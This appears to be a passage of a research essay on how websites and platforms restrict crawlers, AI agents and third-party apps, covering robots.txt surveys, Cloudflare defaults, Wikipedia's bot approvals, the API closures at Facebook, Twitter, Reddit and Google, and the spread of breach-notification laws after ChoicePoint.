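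The newest measurements each cover a single point in time, and their results differ considerably. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) uses smaller national samples. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) samples young business-software and finance companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

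| Source and date | Sites | What counts as blocking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top million | GPTBot fully blocked | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top thousand | GPTBot blocked | 25.2% |
| Zyte, September 2026 | "Top sites" | Closed to AI crawlers that obey the file | Nearly 40% |
| Mehri and colleagues, October 2026 | 569 start-ups | At least one training crawler blocked | 3.2% |
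| Atalaya AI, October 2026 | 266 popular sites, mostly American | At least one of eight training crawlers blocked | 29.3% |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000 | GPTBot blocked | 16.8% |

Survey results differ in large part because the surveys cover different sites and define a block differently. A site that refuses only ByteDance's crawler counts as blocking in Atalaya AI's survey, but not in one that checks only for GPTBot.

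A small choice of method can also shift the measured blocking rate more than real changes in site policy do. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, but that figure counted 715 sites that denied access to their robots.txt file, which under RFC 9309 means no restrictions. Without them, the share fell to 16.8%. By comparison, no crawler's share moved by more than 0.2 points in the six days between AnswerIndex's two surveys.

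Blocking of GPTBot may have levelled off. AnswerIndex found that 16.8% of the top 10,000 sites block it. That figure falls between the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found more than a year earlier, which were 25.2% for the top thousand sites and 13.4% for the top 100,000. The lists and methods differ, so this is weak evidence, but a doubling in the blocking rate would probably have been visible. Mehri and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues also found an early surge followed by slower growth.

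Blocking AI crawlers appears to have become the norm only among certain groups of sites. In 2025, 55% of news outlets rated highly factual by the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites.

### Incident, name or money

No incident explains why restrictions on AI crawlers spread in the summer of 2023. Publishers objected to AI companies copying their work, but the copying had gone on for years, and no particular crawl that summer alarmed them.

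The timing fits much better with when each crawler's name became public. Blocking of GPTBot rose once site owners had a name to put in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that blocking of Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Perplexity's PerplexityBot also grew after those crawlers became public. If general anger at automated visitors had been the cause, blocking of Googlebot should have risen too.

OpenAI's announcement also made the news, and several organisations used it to urge sites to block AI crawlers. Some site owners may have acted because of this campaign and would have found another way to refuse if OpenAI had never published its crawler's name. The data can't fully separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of publishing the name.

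Newspapers are much more likely than shops to block AI crawlers by name, and money explains the difference better than the existence of a name does. A newspaper can sell its archive to an AI company, and it loses readers if a chatbot summarises its articles. A shop wants people to find its products. The 569 start-ups in Mehri's sample mostly publish marketing and documentation, and 82% of them didn't mention any AI crawler in their robots.txt files.

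Licensing deals support the same conclusion. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other papers allowed crawlers from OpenAI, with which they had agreements, but barred other AI crawlers. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, closed its consumer news sites to all bots except those on a list. Deck reports that the Journal's list has more than 60 names, including three OpenAI scrapers. Nolly Evans, an executive at Dow Jones, said the change "signals to third parties that they must negotiate" for access. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) describes similar lists at Reuters and Time.

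Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers bar all bots by default, so Dow Jones is still unusual in allowing only the bots it lists. Under this policy, new bots are refused automatically and their operators must ask for access, whereas a publisher that blocks bots by name has to learn about each new one before it can refuse it.

Some site owners do have a problem with server load. Willison (2026) quotes Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the servers for the Linux kernel's source code, as saying that scrapers use more processor time than all legitimate visitors together, and that at any moment 14 processor cores do nothing but prepare pages for them. That is a good reason for a volunteer-supported project to block scrapers. Server load doesn't explain the newspapers' exceptions, because a licensed crawler puts the same load on a server as an unlicensed one.

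Fear of losing traffic also limits blocking. Google has a separate name, Google-Extended, that sites can use to refuse some AI uses of their content. But Willison objects that Google uses the same crawler name for search and for training, which forces sites to accept both or lose their place in search results. Site owners mostly refuse crawlers they can do without. Competition similarly keeps some business-software companies open to agents.

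AI-crawler blocking came before any major incident. It followed a slower and more disputed harm, the loss of readers and possible licence fees.

### Do crawlers obey?

Compliance with robots.txt depends on the crawler and the rules in the file. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 by changing the robots.txt files on their own institution's servers and observing how 130 self-declared bots behaved. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

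Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite the same study, along with the one by Liu and colleagues, as evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Both conclusions can be right, because large companies publish the names of their training crawlers and have reputations to protect, while many other bots have no published name and operators with no reputation at stake. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, add that some apparent disobedience comes from spoofing, in which a bot identifies itself as someone else's. If "GPTBot" appears in a site's log after the owner has blocked it, the visits may come from a different bot using that name.

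According to Koster, public pressure restrained robot writers in 1995. Courts have sometimes helped too. In 2000 eBay won an order against Bidder's Edge, whose bot had kept copying its auction listings. eBay's lawyer told eWeek that the company had likened robots.txt to "a no trespassing sign". But lawsuits are a slow way to deal with thousands of bots, and some publishers now use technical blocks. People Inc., a magazine publisher, went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000 when it began to block by default in early 2026.

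### Cloudflare's default settings

Most website owners can't maintain a list of 30,000 bots. Many leave the job to Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors and can block requests before they reach the site.

The Decoder reports that Cloudflare's customers have been able to block all AI crawlers with one click since July 2024. A year later the company made blocking the default for new sites and introduced a system for charging crawlers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025).

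In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single setting with three, for search, training and agents. Cloudflare (2026) defines the agent category as automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf", which covers both chatbots that fetch a page for a user and agents that operate a browser. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from September 15, new sites would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with adverts. Search crawlers would still be allowed, and owners could change any setting.

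Cloudflare's default restricts agents on pages with adverts because, according to The Decoder, it treats an advert as a sign that the site wants human visitors. Checkout pages usually have no adverts, so the default leaves agents free to buy things there. A default designed to prevent accidents would more likely restrict checkout pages than pages with adverts.

One company's default setting can change many sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network company signs up 100,000 new sites a month and blocks agents by default on pages with adverts. If half the sites show adverts and nine in ten owners never change the settings, 45,000 more sites a month will refuse agents on some pages without their owners having chosen to. If the company applied the same default to 5 million existing sites, 2.25 million would change on the same day, assuming the same proportions.

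It is not entirely clear which websites Cloudflare's September change affected. *Block AI Bots*, part of Cloudflare's technical documentation, mentions only new domains. *Cloudflare Adds New Ways to Identify and Manage AI Crawlers*, a guide by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, also includes existing free customers who had never changed their settings. Cloudflare is the better source on its own product, but the difference could be a very large number of websites.

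A single supplier's scheduled product change could make many sites adopt identical restrictions at once, which would look much like convergence triggered by an incident. It therefore makes sense to check whether sites that changed together share a supplier before looking for an incident, and to count the supplier's decision once.

Surveys of robots.txt can also miss such a change, because Cloudflare can block a visitor without changing the file. Mehri and colleagues found markers of a Cloudflare-managed section in only one of the 496 files they read.

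Cloudflare's default policy for agents took effect after the Hugging Face breach, but the company had announced it on July 1, before the breach became public, and justified it by the interests of sites that depend on advertising. The policy preceded harm, at least the kind an agent does by misusing someone's account.

### Agents without a name to list

In 1995, Koster worried about something like today's agents. Some programmers wanted to give ordinary users their own robots, which would search the web from the user's computer. Koster thought this was dangerous because there could be so many users and because nobody could fix a faulty robot once people had copies. He argued that programmers shouldn't distribute such robots, and he persuaded at least some of them to cancel their releases. This small restriction came before such agents had done any harm, and it worked because a few programmers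 were willing to listen.

Robots.txt suits a crawler that has a name and visits many sites for one company. Some agents fit that description, such as ChatGPT-User, which may request a page when someone asks ChatGPT to read it. A site can list ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt file, and about 6.5% of the top million sites blocked it in 2025.

An agent that works inside a person's own browser is harder to list by name. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026) tested how merchants' sites treat different kinds of automated visitor. Two of the three test programs identified themselves. The third, an AI assistant in an ordinary browser with its user present, sent that browser's usual user-agent string, so sites could not single it out by name, just as Amazon could not with Comet.

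The problem extends beyond browsers on people's own computers. Manic (2026) reports in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon could not use robots.txt against Meta's Muse because Muse did not provide a name to list in the file.

Agents that do identify themselves may get worse treatment. Of 555 merchant sites in the study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, 105 (18.9%) had a home page that neither of the declared programs could read. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Some of these barriers are probably ordinary bot defences rather than decisions about agents. But such figures give agent companies a reason not to identify their agents, which is a problem for any system that relies on honest identification. Signed identities solve part of this problem, but only if sites let the signed agents in.

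Robots.txt also covers only access to pages, while the danger from an agent is mostly in what it does on them. The small manufacturer's accounting system could use the file to bar a crawler from an invoice page. It couldn't use the file to let an agent read the invoice but not pay it, or pay only bills below $500. Those limits require an account, permissions and a way to check them.

### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

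Wikipedia has had rules for programs that edit its pages, as well as those that read them, for more than twenty years. In October 2002 a volunteer, Derek Ramsey, used a program called rambot to create about 30,000 articles on American towns and counties from census data. Many editors found the articles useful, but they flooded the list of recent changes, which volunteers use to catch vandalism, and some people disliked having so many formulaic articles. As with robots.txt, the rules came after minor harm. The community wrote a policy for bots and began to mark bot accounts so that editors could hide bot edits from the list.

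On the English Wikipedia, someone who wants to run a bot now has to describe its task and how often it will edit. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss the request and usually allow a short trial, often of a few dozen edits. If the trial goes well, they approve the bot for that task only. The operator is responsible for its mistakes, and an administrator can block it at once if it malfunctions. This is an approved route on the five-step scale.

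An AI agent that edits without a person checking each change counts as a bot, so its operator also needs approval. In March 2026, editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an account that an AI agent had been using to write articles without approval. The same month, they adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as copyediting and translation. They were responding to a growing amount of poor AI-written text, which was again a minor harm. Much of that text came from people pasting in a chatbot's answers.

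The block on TomWikiAssist needed no new rule because the existing one depends on how an account edits, not on the technology behind it. The approval process may suit agents less well. Fifty test edits give a fair idea of how a bot that only repairs broken links will handle the next thousand. A general-purpose agent can also rewrite biographies, and a trial of its link repairs reveals little about how well it would do that. Wikipedia can approve an agent for a single narrow job, but the operator then loses most of the agent's advantage over an ordinary bot.

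## API shutdowns by social platforms

Social platforms have much more control over outside software than a website has with robots.txt, because apps connect to them with API keys that the platform can cancel. Platforms were restricting outside developers years before AI agents existed. In several cases, a platform opened its API and developers built apps that made the platform more useful. It later narrowed access, after it had built its own versions of those apps or its data had become valuable for something new.

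Reddit, a discussion forum site, went through the whole sequence. An outside developer released the first mobile app for the site in 2009, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). Reddit bought another developer's app in 2014 and did not launch its own until 2016. By May 2023, the outside app Apollo had about 900,000 daily users. It closed at the end of June, after Reddit set an API price that its developer could not afford.

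### Twitter's user caps of 2012

On August 16, 2012, Twitter (now X) announced new rules for apps that people used in place of its own. Such an app needed permission to have more than 100,000 user tokens (Twitter, 2012). Each token connects one person's account to one app, so the rule capped the number of users. An app already over the limit could double its users, then had to stop adding more.

Twitter said it wanted to give users a consistent experience and better protect against malicious use. The second reason fits the new rule requiring every app to identify itself, but it fits the cap poorly, because most other kinds of app could have a million users before they had to talk to Twitter. The company also said it wanted to encourage analytics services and tools for businesses, and to limit some of the apps consumers used to read and write tweets. It had been telling developers for nearly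 eighteen months not to copy its own app.

The cap did not immediately shut down any existing app. Red Sweater's *Twitter’s Token Rush* (2012), a post on a software developer's blog, called the change hostile to developers and said tokens were already gaining value because they had become scarce.

### Facebook's limits on friends' data

From April 2010, an app on Facebook could collect data about its users' friends, including birthdays, photos, religion and work history, even if the friends had never installed it. In 2012 Facebook settled allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, that it had misled people about this sharing, but the sharing continued.

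According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook had decided by August 2013 to end apps' access to data about users' friends. An internal document gave privacy as the reason, stating that users should not be able to act "as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the next month found that one app had made over 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users.

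Facebook's emails also show a commercial motive. Damian Collins, then chair of a British parliamentary committee, published a selection of them in *Summary of key issues from the Six4Three files*. In October 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, considered charging developers about ten cents per user per year to read data, a fee they could cover by buying adverts. Later that month he wrote that he was coming round to restricting access to data about users' friends. In the same email he doubted that leaks posed much strategic risk, and he could not think of a case where data passing from one developer to another had caused Facebook "a real issue".

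In September 2013, a Facebook employee proposed that apps should have to spend $250,000 a year on the company's mobile adverts to keep access to certain data. A policy memo ruled out some developers whatever they paid, because they wanted to build their own networks. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, Facebook cut off its access to friend lists the same day. The emails came out of a lawsuit against Facebook, and Collins chose which to publish, so they probably make the company look more calculating than its full correspondence would. However, the Justice Department's complaint independently describes the $250,000 threshold.

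Facebook announced the change on April 30, 2014. Spehar (2014) told developers in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. Facebook would also review any app that asked for more than a public profile, an email address and a list of friends. The rules applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps had a year to adapt.

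### The harvest of summer 2014

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, got its data during that year. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had an app registered with Facebook. On May 29, 2014, four weeks after Facebook's announcement, he set up a company. The company signed a contract with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica on June 4, and Kogan then repurposed his existing app for the work.

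Over the summer, a survey firm recruited Americans, for a few dollars each, to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts to an app. Participants were told the app would not download anything that could identify them, but it collected their Facebook IDs. Through the 250,000 to 270,000 participants, Kogan obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per participant. He used the participants' answers to train an algorithm that estimated personality from the pages people had "liked", then applied it to the friends, who had not taken the survey.

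A new app could not have collected the friends' data. The FTC states that Kogan's exemption was part of his appeal as a partner.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30, 2014 | Facebook ends access to friends' data for new apps |
| Summer 2014 | Kogan's older app collects data on 50 to 65 million friends |
| April 30, 2015 | The limit reaches existing apps, with private exceptions |
| December 2015 | Newspapers report Cambridge Analytica's use of the data, and Facebook demands its deletion |
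| March 2018 | The story becomes a scandal, and Facebook promises an audit of apps |
| April 4, 2018 | Facebook announces much wider cuts |
| June 2018 | The last private exceptions end |

The restriction worked once it was in force. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) explained that, from April 30, 2015, Facebook would remove every permission that an app had not cleared through review. After that date, an ordinary developer could not repeat what Kogan had done. Without the extra year Facebook gave existing apps, Kogan could not have done it either, at least not by this method.

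Facebook's April 2015 restrictions on friends' data left a good deal of data and access in place. Facebook could not recall data that developers had already copied. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate certified that they had deleted theirs, but according to the FTC, some people or organisations still had the data or models built from it. More than two dozen favoured developers also kept access to friends' data after April 2015, some of them for years, while Facebook told the public that this access had ended. Apps could also still collect information about people who had never agreed to share it, for instance by reading an event's guest list or a group's member list.

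### What the scandal added

Facebook first responded in March 2018 by promising to audit apps that had collected large amounts of data before the 2014 rules. It also said, in *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (Facebook, 2018), that it would cut off any app a person had not used for three months. Two weeks later, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) listed nine changes. Apps lost access to event guest lists and group member lists. Every app now needed Facebook's approval to use its interfaces for groups or pages, and no app could ask for a user's religion, politics or relationship status. Facebook also disabled searching for people by phone number, which scrapers had abused so widely that Facebook thought most of its users had probably been affected. In July, *A Platform Update* (Archibong, 2018) announced more restrictions, and Facebook began to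 require a signed contract and proof that the developer was a real business for the most sensitive permissions.

Schroepfer also estimated in the announcement that Cambridge Analytica might have obtained the data of up to 87 million people, so the scandal almost certainly prompted the changes. But most of the nine changes closed gaps unrelated to Kogan's method, which Facebook had blocked for ordinary apps three years earlier. Facebook could have closed these other gaps at any time.

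Facebook had also known about the improper sale of data since December 2015, according to the complaint by SEC (2019), the US financial regulator. Over the next 27 months, Facebook demanded that the data be deleted but did not cut access on this scale. It then did so within weeks of the public outcry. The timing of the wider restrictions seems to have depended more on publicity than on the harm or Facebook's knowledge of it.

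Facebook's history gives some support to both hypotheses about AI agents. The company limited access for reasons of revenue, rivalry and privacy before Cambridge Analytica was publicly known, and it tightened access much further after the scandal. Whether the early limit came before the incident depends on the date used. Facebook announced the limit before the data harvest, enforced it on existing apps after the harvest, and had it fully in place only in June 2018. Dating a restriction on AI agents therefore requires knowing when the platform publishes the rule, when the rule reaches agents that already have access, and who is exempt.

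### Google+ and the Gmail limits

In early 2018 Google began reviewing what outside developers could do with its users' data. In March it found a flaw in the API of Google+, its social network. Through the flaw, an app could read profile details that its user's friends had shared with that user but not made public. Google fixed the flaw at once but did not disclose it until October, in *Project Strobe*.

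The flaw may have exposed the profiles of up to 500,000 accounts, and up to 438 apps might have used the API. Google found no evidence of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks and so could not check earlier activity.

Google closed the consumer version of Google+ partly because of the flaw and partly because few people wanted the service. Ninety per cent of visits lasted less than five seconds. Google originally planned to close it over ten months. After finding another flaw, which had given developers improper access for six days, it brought the closure forward by four months and decided to shut down the APIs within 90 days.

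The same review produced stricter rules for products that people did use. Only apps that directly improved email, such as mail programs and backup services, could ask for access to a consumer's Gmail, and they had to pass a security assessment. On Android phones, only a person's default app for calls or texts could ask to read call logs and messages, with a few exceptions. Google argued that people who grant an app access have a particular use in mind. It did not cite a breach as the reason for either rule.

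### Twitter and Reddit start to charge

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On February 1, 2023, the company announced that it would end free access to its API on February 9. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'* quotes Musk blaming "bot scammers & opinion manipulators", who could create 100,000 bots for free. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023) described the change as a way to make money. Twitter had also banned other companies' apps for reading and posting tweets, and those companies could not avoid the ban by paying.

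Musk's explanation became harder to accept a few days later. Fortune (2023) reported that after the makers of popular bots complained, he promised a free version of the API for bots with "good content". It would allow posting but not reading. Scam bots need to post, while researchers and AI companies need to read, so Twitter was proposing to charge for the less dangerous activity. A policy aimed mainly at spam would have charged for posting and left reading free, or at least charged for both.

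Reddit announced its own API charges in April 2023, to take effect on July 1. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that AI companies had been training language models on Reddit's comments for free. Apps that made more than 100 requests a minute would pay 24 cents per 1,000 calls. Christian Selig, who developed the app Apollo, estimated that this would cost him about $20 million a year, or about $22 a year for each of Apollo's daily users. In a transcript he published of a call with Reddit, Selig put Apollo's monthly volume at 7 billion requests, which would cost $1.68 million at Reddit's price.

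Huffman disputed the estimate. He told Grantham-Philips (2023), in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*, that supporting third-party apps cost Reddit about $10 million a year in infrastructure, and that "we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on". If both men were right, Apollo's bill alone would have been twice what Reddit said it spent on infrastructure for third-party apps, so the price would have covered more than that cost.

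The price also applied to outside apps such as Apollo, which trained no language models. Reddit exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for disabled users, so it could have exempted Apollo too. But Apollo's users saw none of Reddit's adverts, and Reddit was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Moving those users to the official app could earn Reddit money even if Apollo never paid. Four of the most popular outside apps announced that they would close, according to OPB's *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman* (2023).

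### The effect on users and researchers

Nearly 9,000 Reddit forums went dark in protest in June 2023, and many observers expected users to leave. Waltenberger and colleagues tested this by following 9,125 people who had posted in the forums for six outside apps. The number of these people active each day was 22% lower in the four months after July than in the four months before June. Of those who had publicly threatened to leave, 45% did so. The researchers found no discernible effect on activity in the ten general forums most popular with the group.

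People who post in a forum about an app are presumably fonder of it than its other users, so 22% may be too high for outside apps as a whole. Either way, Reddit lost very little. Apollo users could read the same discussions in the official app, but they would lose those discussions if they left Reddit. Shoppers whose AI agents cannot enter Amazon are in a similar position, which is a reason to doubt that a dominant platform will lose many customers by blocking agents.

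Twitter's cheapest paid plan gave researchers 10,000 tweets a month for $100, according to Nieman Lab, so collecting a million tweets would have taken over eight years. Plans for large customers began at $42,000 a month. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt (2024) expected the decline in studies based on Twitter's data to continue after 2023, because academic papers appear long after their authors collect the data. The revised paper counts 33,306 such studies from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year grew by about 25% annually until 2022, stalled in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024.

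EU law now requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 180 survey responses from researchers about this access. Most of those who had applied to a platform had been refused or had heard nothing. Many researchers had turned to scraping the sites without permission. When an API is closed, some people evidently move to a channel that the platform can monitor less well. Agents that log in through a browser with a customer's password already use such a channel.

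### Did one closure lead to another?

Reddit's announcement came about two months after Twitter's, and Mimizuka and colleagues describe Reddit as following Twitter's lead. In an interview that June, Huffman said he had talked with Musk a few times. 512 Pixels, a technology blog, quotes the interviewer's summary that Huffman saw Musk's management of Twitter as an example for Reddit. But Huffman was discussing Musk's cost-cutting and layoffs, not the API, when he said he had learned from Twitter that "we can build a really good business in this space".

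Both companies also wanted revenue, and the success of language models had just made large collections of human conversation valuable. Websites began to block AI crawlers later in 2023. Reddit might have introduced its charges that year even if Twitter had kept its API free. Twitter's example probably made the decision easier, since Fortune (2023) observed in June that the outrage over Twitter's changes had hardly reached ordinary users. The two companies' rules had little in common beyond charging for access. Twitter banned rival apps, while Reddit priced them out and left 98% of apps on free access.

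The evidence that Google imitated Facebook is even weaker. Google's October 2018 announcement came six months after Facebook's cuts, but it does not mention Facebook, and Google says it began its review at the start of the year, before the scandal broke. The scandal may have affected how strict Google was, since any company with a similar flaw had reason to fear being compared to Facebook, but Google has made no statement confirming this.

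### Six closures by cause

In the table, "commercial" means that the platform closed access for revenue, cost or advantage over rivals, and no particular incident prompted the closure. "Incident-triggered" means that an incident prompted the closure and commercial gain played no visible part. "Mixed" means that both an incident and commercial gain played a part.

| Closure | Main rule | Stated reason | Code |
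|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2012 | 100,000-user cap on rival apps | Consistent experience and less abuse | Commercial |
| Facebook, 2014 to 2015 | No access to friends' data | Users' control of their data | Commercial |
| Facebook, 2018 | Approval for most access, and less data | Protection of data after Cambridge Analytica | Incident-triggered |
| Google, 2018 | Google+ closed, Gmail and phone data limited | Low use, a flaw and privacy | Mixed |
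| Twitter, 2023 | Payment for access | Scam bots | Commercial |
| Reddit, 2023 | 24 cents per 1,000 calls for heavy use | Cost and AI training | Commercial |

That makes four commercial closures, one triggered by an incident and one mixed. Classifying Facebook's early limit as commercial is the most debatable choice. Its staff had real privacy concerns, and a regulator had already accused the company of deception over the same data. If that accusation counts as an incident, the case becomes mixed and only three closures are commercial. Google's flaw barely counts as an incident, because nobody has shown that it harmed anyone.

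The table omits CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram that Meta closed in 2024, because it was a monitoring service and not an API on which developers built apps. The six well-known cases in the table are not a representative sample, and they involve only four companies. Still, the count is some evidence that social platforms did not need an incident to close their APIs. The largest incident did lead to the most detailed security rules, with approvals, contracts and narrower permissions, while closures for commercial reasons mostly led to caps and prices.

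### How far this carries to business software

Apollo's users either paid its developer, Christian Selig, or used the app for free. They were not Reddit's customers, and Selig had no long-term contract fixing the price of the API. A manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices is in a stronger position, because it pays the accounting platform directly and can object to a new restriction when its contract comes up for renewal. Business software vendors are therefore less likely to shut agents out at a few months' notice, and more likely to charge for their access or negotiate.

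The social platforms were more lenient with business customers. Twitter capped consumer apps but encouraged tools for businesses in the same announcement. In 2018 Google exempted customers of G Suite, its paid package of office software, from the new Gmail limits. Google reasoned that a G Suite customer has an administrator who already decides which apps the staff may connect. If an agent incident alarms business-software companies, they could respond similarly, by giving each customer's administrator more control over agents instead of banning agents for everyone.

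Large customers will probably get exceptions to limits on agent access. Facebook considered developers' advertising spending when it decided who kept access, and the emails that Collins published show it arranging special access to friend data for Netflix and Lyft. A bank that spends millions a year with a software vendor has at least as much bargaining power. Business platforms may therefore be more open to their largest customers, whose agents could do the most damage, than their published policies suggest.

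The harm also falls on different people. Cambridge Analytica's data came mostly from people who had never used Kogan's app, and who could have refused only by finding a setting separate from Facebook's main privacy controls. If the manufacturer's own agent paid a forged invoice, the manufacturer would bear much of the loss, so it has reason to want safeguards before anything goes wrong and may accept restrictions that Apollo's users would have resented.

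Contracts also make it harder for a business platform to apply a new rule to everyone at once. SAP, for example, lets customers suspend its block on one data interface until the end of 2026. During such a transition, a platform can have a strict policy for new agents while older ones keep their original permissions. Kogan's app collected its data during a similar transition, under the permissions it already had.

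## How often incidents produce common rules in other fields

Only one of the six API closures by social platforms clearly followed an incident, the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Other fields have more dramatic examples. Every American utility with a reactor had joined the same safety body within two years of a 1979 accident at one nuclear plant. After a data broker admitted in 2005 that it had sold personal records to criminals, 34 states copied a California law within two years, though none of them had copied it before. But people remember these cases because reforms followed, so the cases don't show how often incidents lead to common rules.

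### Why one incident can move many organisations

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described how a problem can go unsolved for years until Congress suddenly acts on it. He pictured three separate streams: problems that worry people, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A "policy window" opens when all three come together, and usually closes soon. A "focusing event" such as a plane crash can open one.

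*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) uses a stricter definition. A potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Birkland looks for its effects over the next two years and warns that there may be none.

Companies can react to an incident much as legislators do, partly because it changes their estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that platforms see an 80% chance that agents cause a serious incident at a given platform in 1% of years, and a 20% chance that the figure is 10%. Their average estimate is 2.8% a year. An incident then hits a platform much like theirs. This is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so their belief in that figure rises from 20% to 71%, and their average estimate rises to 7.4%. In the two-platform game used earlier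 to model competition, platform A restricted agents when the yearly chance reached 2%, and B when it reached 4%, so only A would restrict agents before the incident, and both would after it. A year without an incident would have lowered the estimate only slightly, to 2.7%.

How much an incident changes people's estimate of the risk depends on what they expected. In slides on crises and regulation, the legal scholar Wiener (2014) notes that an event may seem more scandalous in a safer society. A platform that had already assumed a 7% risk would have little reason to change its policy after an incident.

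An incident also makes it harder to defend doing nothing. Before anyone has lost money, a company's directors can fairly call a danger speculative. After an incident at a rival, a customer's lawyer can ask why the directors ignored it. The directors can answer that the rest of the industry did nothing either, but this excuse weakens as more competitors act.

Insurers and regulators can then apply one rule to many organisations. An insurer that has just paid a large claim may refuse to renew a policy unless the customer adopts a certain safeguard, and will probably ask its other customers to adopt it too.

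Because a policy window closes quickly, the rule that spreads is often one that somebody has already written. Birkland's example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that didn't lock, but the first major law afterward, the USA Patriot Act, mostly gave investigators and prosecutors powers that some politicians had wanted for years. A similar mismatch between incident and rule could occur with AI agents if platforms responded to a break-in by copying an existing clause on third-party agents, such as SAP's.

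### A rule for counting cases

*Policy Shock* examines how regulation changes after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) observe that people often claim that crises lead to regulation but seldom test the claim. They can't test it with their own cases either, because they deliberately chose crises that were typically followed by some change.

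A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, so calculating one requires a fixed test for the outcome. Here, an incident counts as producing a common rule if fewer than half of a group had the rule when the public learned of the incident, and more than half had it two years later. The group is everyone who could adopt the rule or come under it. Birkland uses the same two-year window, and the same halfway mark defines a norm among platforms.

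Two years may be too short for some reforms. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, writes that the process often takes a decade or more. A longer window would include slow reforms, but also many that had little to do with the incident.

### ChoicePoint and the state laws

California's breach-notification law, in force since July 1, 2003, requires organisations to tell residents when someone obtains their unencrypted personal data. California passed it after a hacker got into state payroll computers in April 2002. The computers held records on more than 260,000 employees, who did not hear about the breach for two months, according to InformationWeek.

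No other state copied the law for the next 19 months. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold Social Security numbers and other details of about 145,000 people to criminals posing as businesses. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reported that the company initially notified only the 35,000 victims in California, the one state that required it to. It agreed to tell the others after attorneys general from 19 states intervened. A Californian official said that nobody would have known about the breach without the state's law, and the breach persuaded other states to pass similar laws.

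By early April, 26 states were considering similar proposals. Stevens (2006), in *Data Security*, counted 22 states with laws by December 2005. The law firm Proskauer reviewed each statute and listed 35 states with laws by January 2007, including California, in *Michigan and Washington, D.C. Become the Latest To Pass Security Breach Notification* (2007). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security* (2007) gives 34 for December 2006. Oklahoma's law covered only state agencies, and Georgia's only data brokers. Without those two, Proskauer's total is 33, about two-thirds of the states.

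None of the other 49 states had acted in the 19 months before ChoicePoint's disclosure, and 34 acted in the 23 months after it. That timing is hard to explain without the incident, and the National Conference of State Legislatures also credits ChoicePoint with prompting the laws, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). But many other disclosures soon followed. *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) describes similar ones by LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank, and cites a count of 80 breaches within eight months. Balleisen associates significant reform with several conditions, including multiple crises close together.

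Most states kept California's basic framework but changed the details. Some required notice whenever an unauthorised person obtained the data, and others only if misuse was likely. Companies with customers in many states had to follow all the versions.

Members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills after the same incident, but Congress passed no general notification law. Regan blames disputes over whether a federal law should override state laws, disagreement about what notices were for, and committees with overlapping responsibilities. Each state could copy an existing model on its own, without the agreement on a single text that Congress needed.

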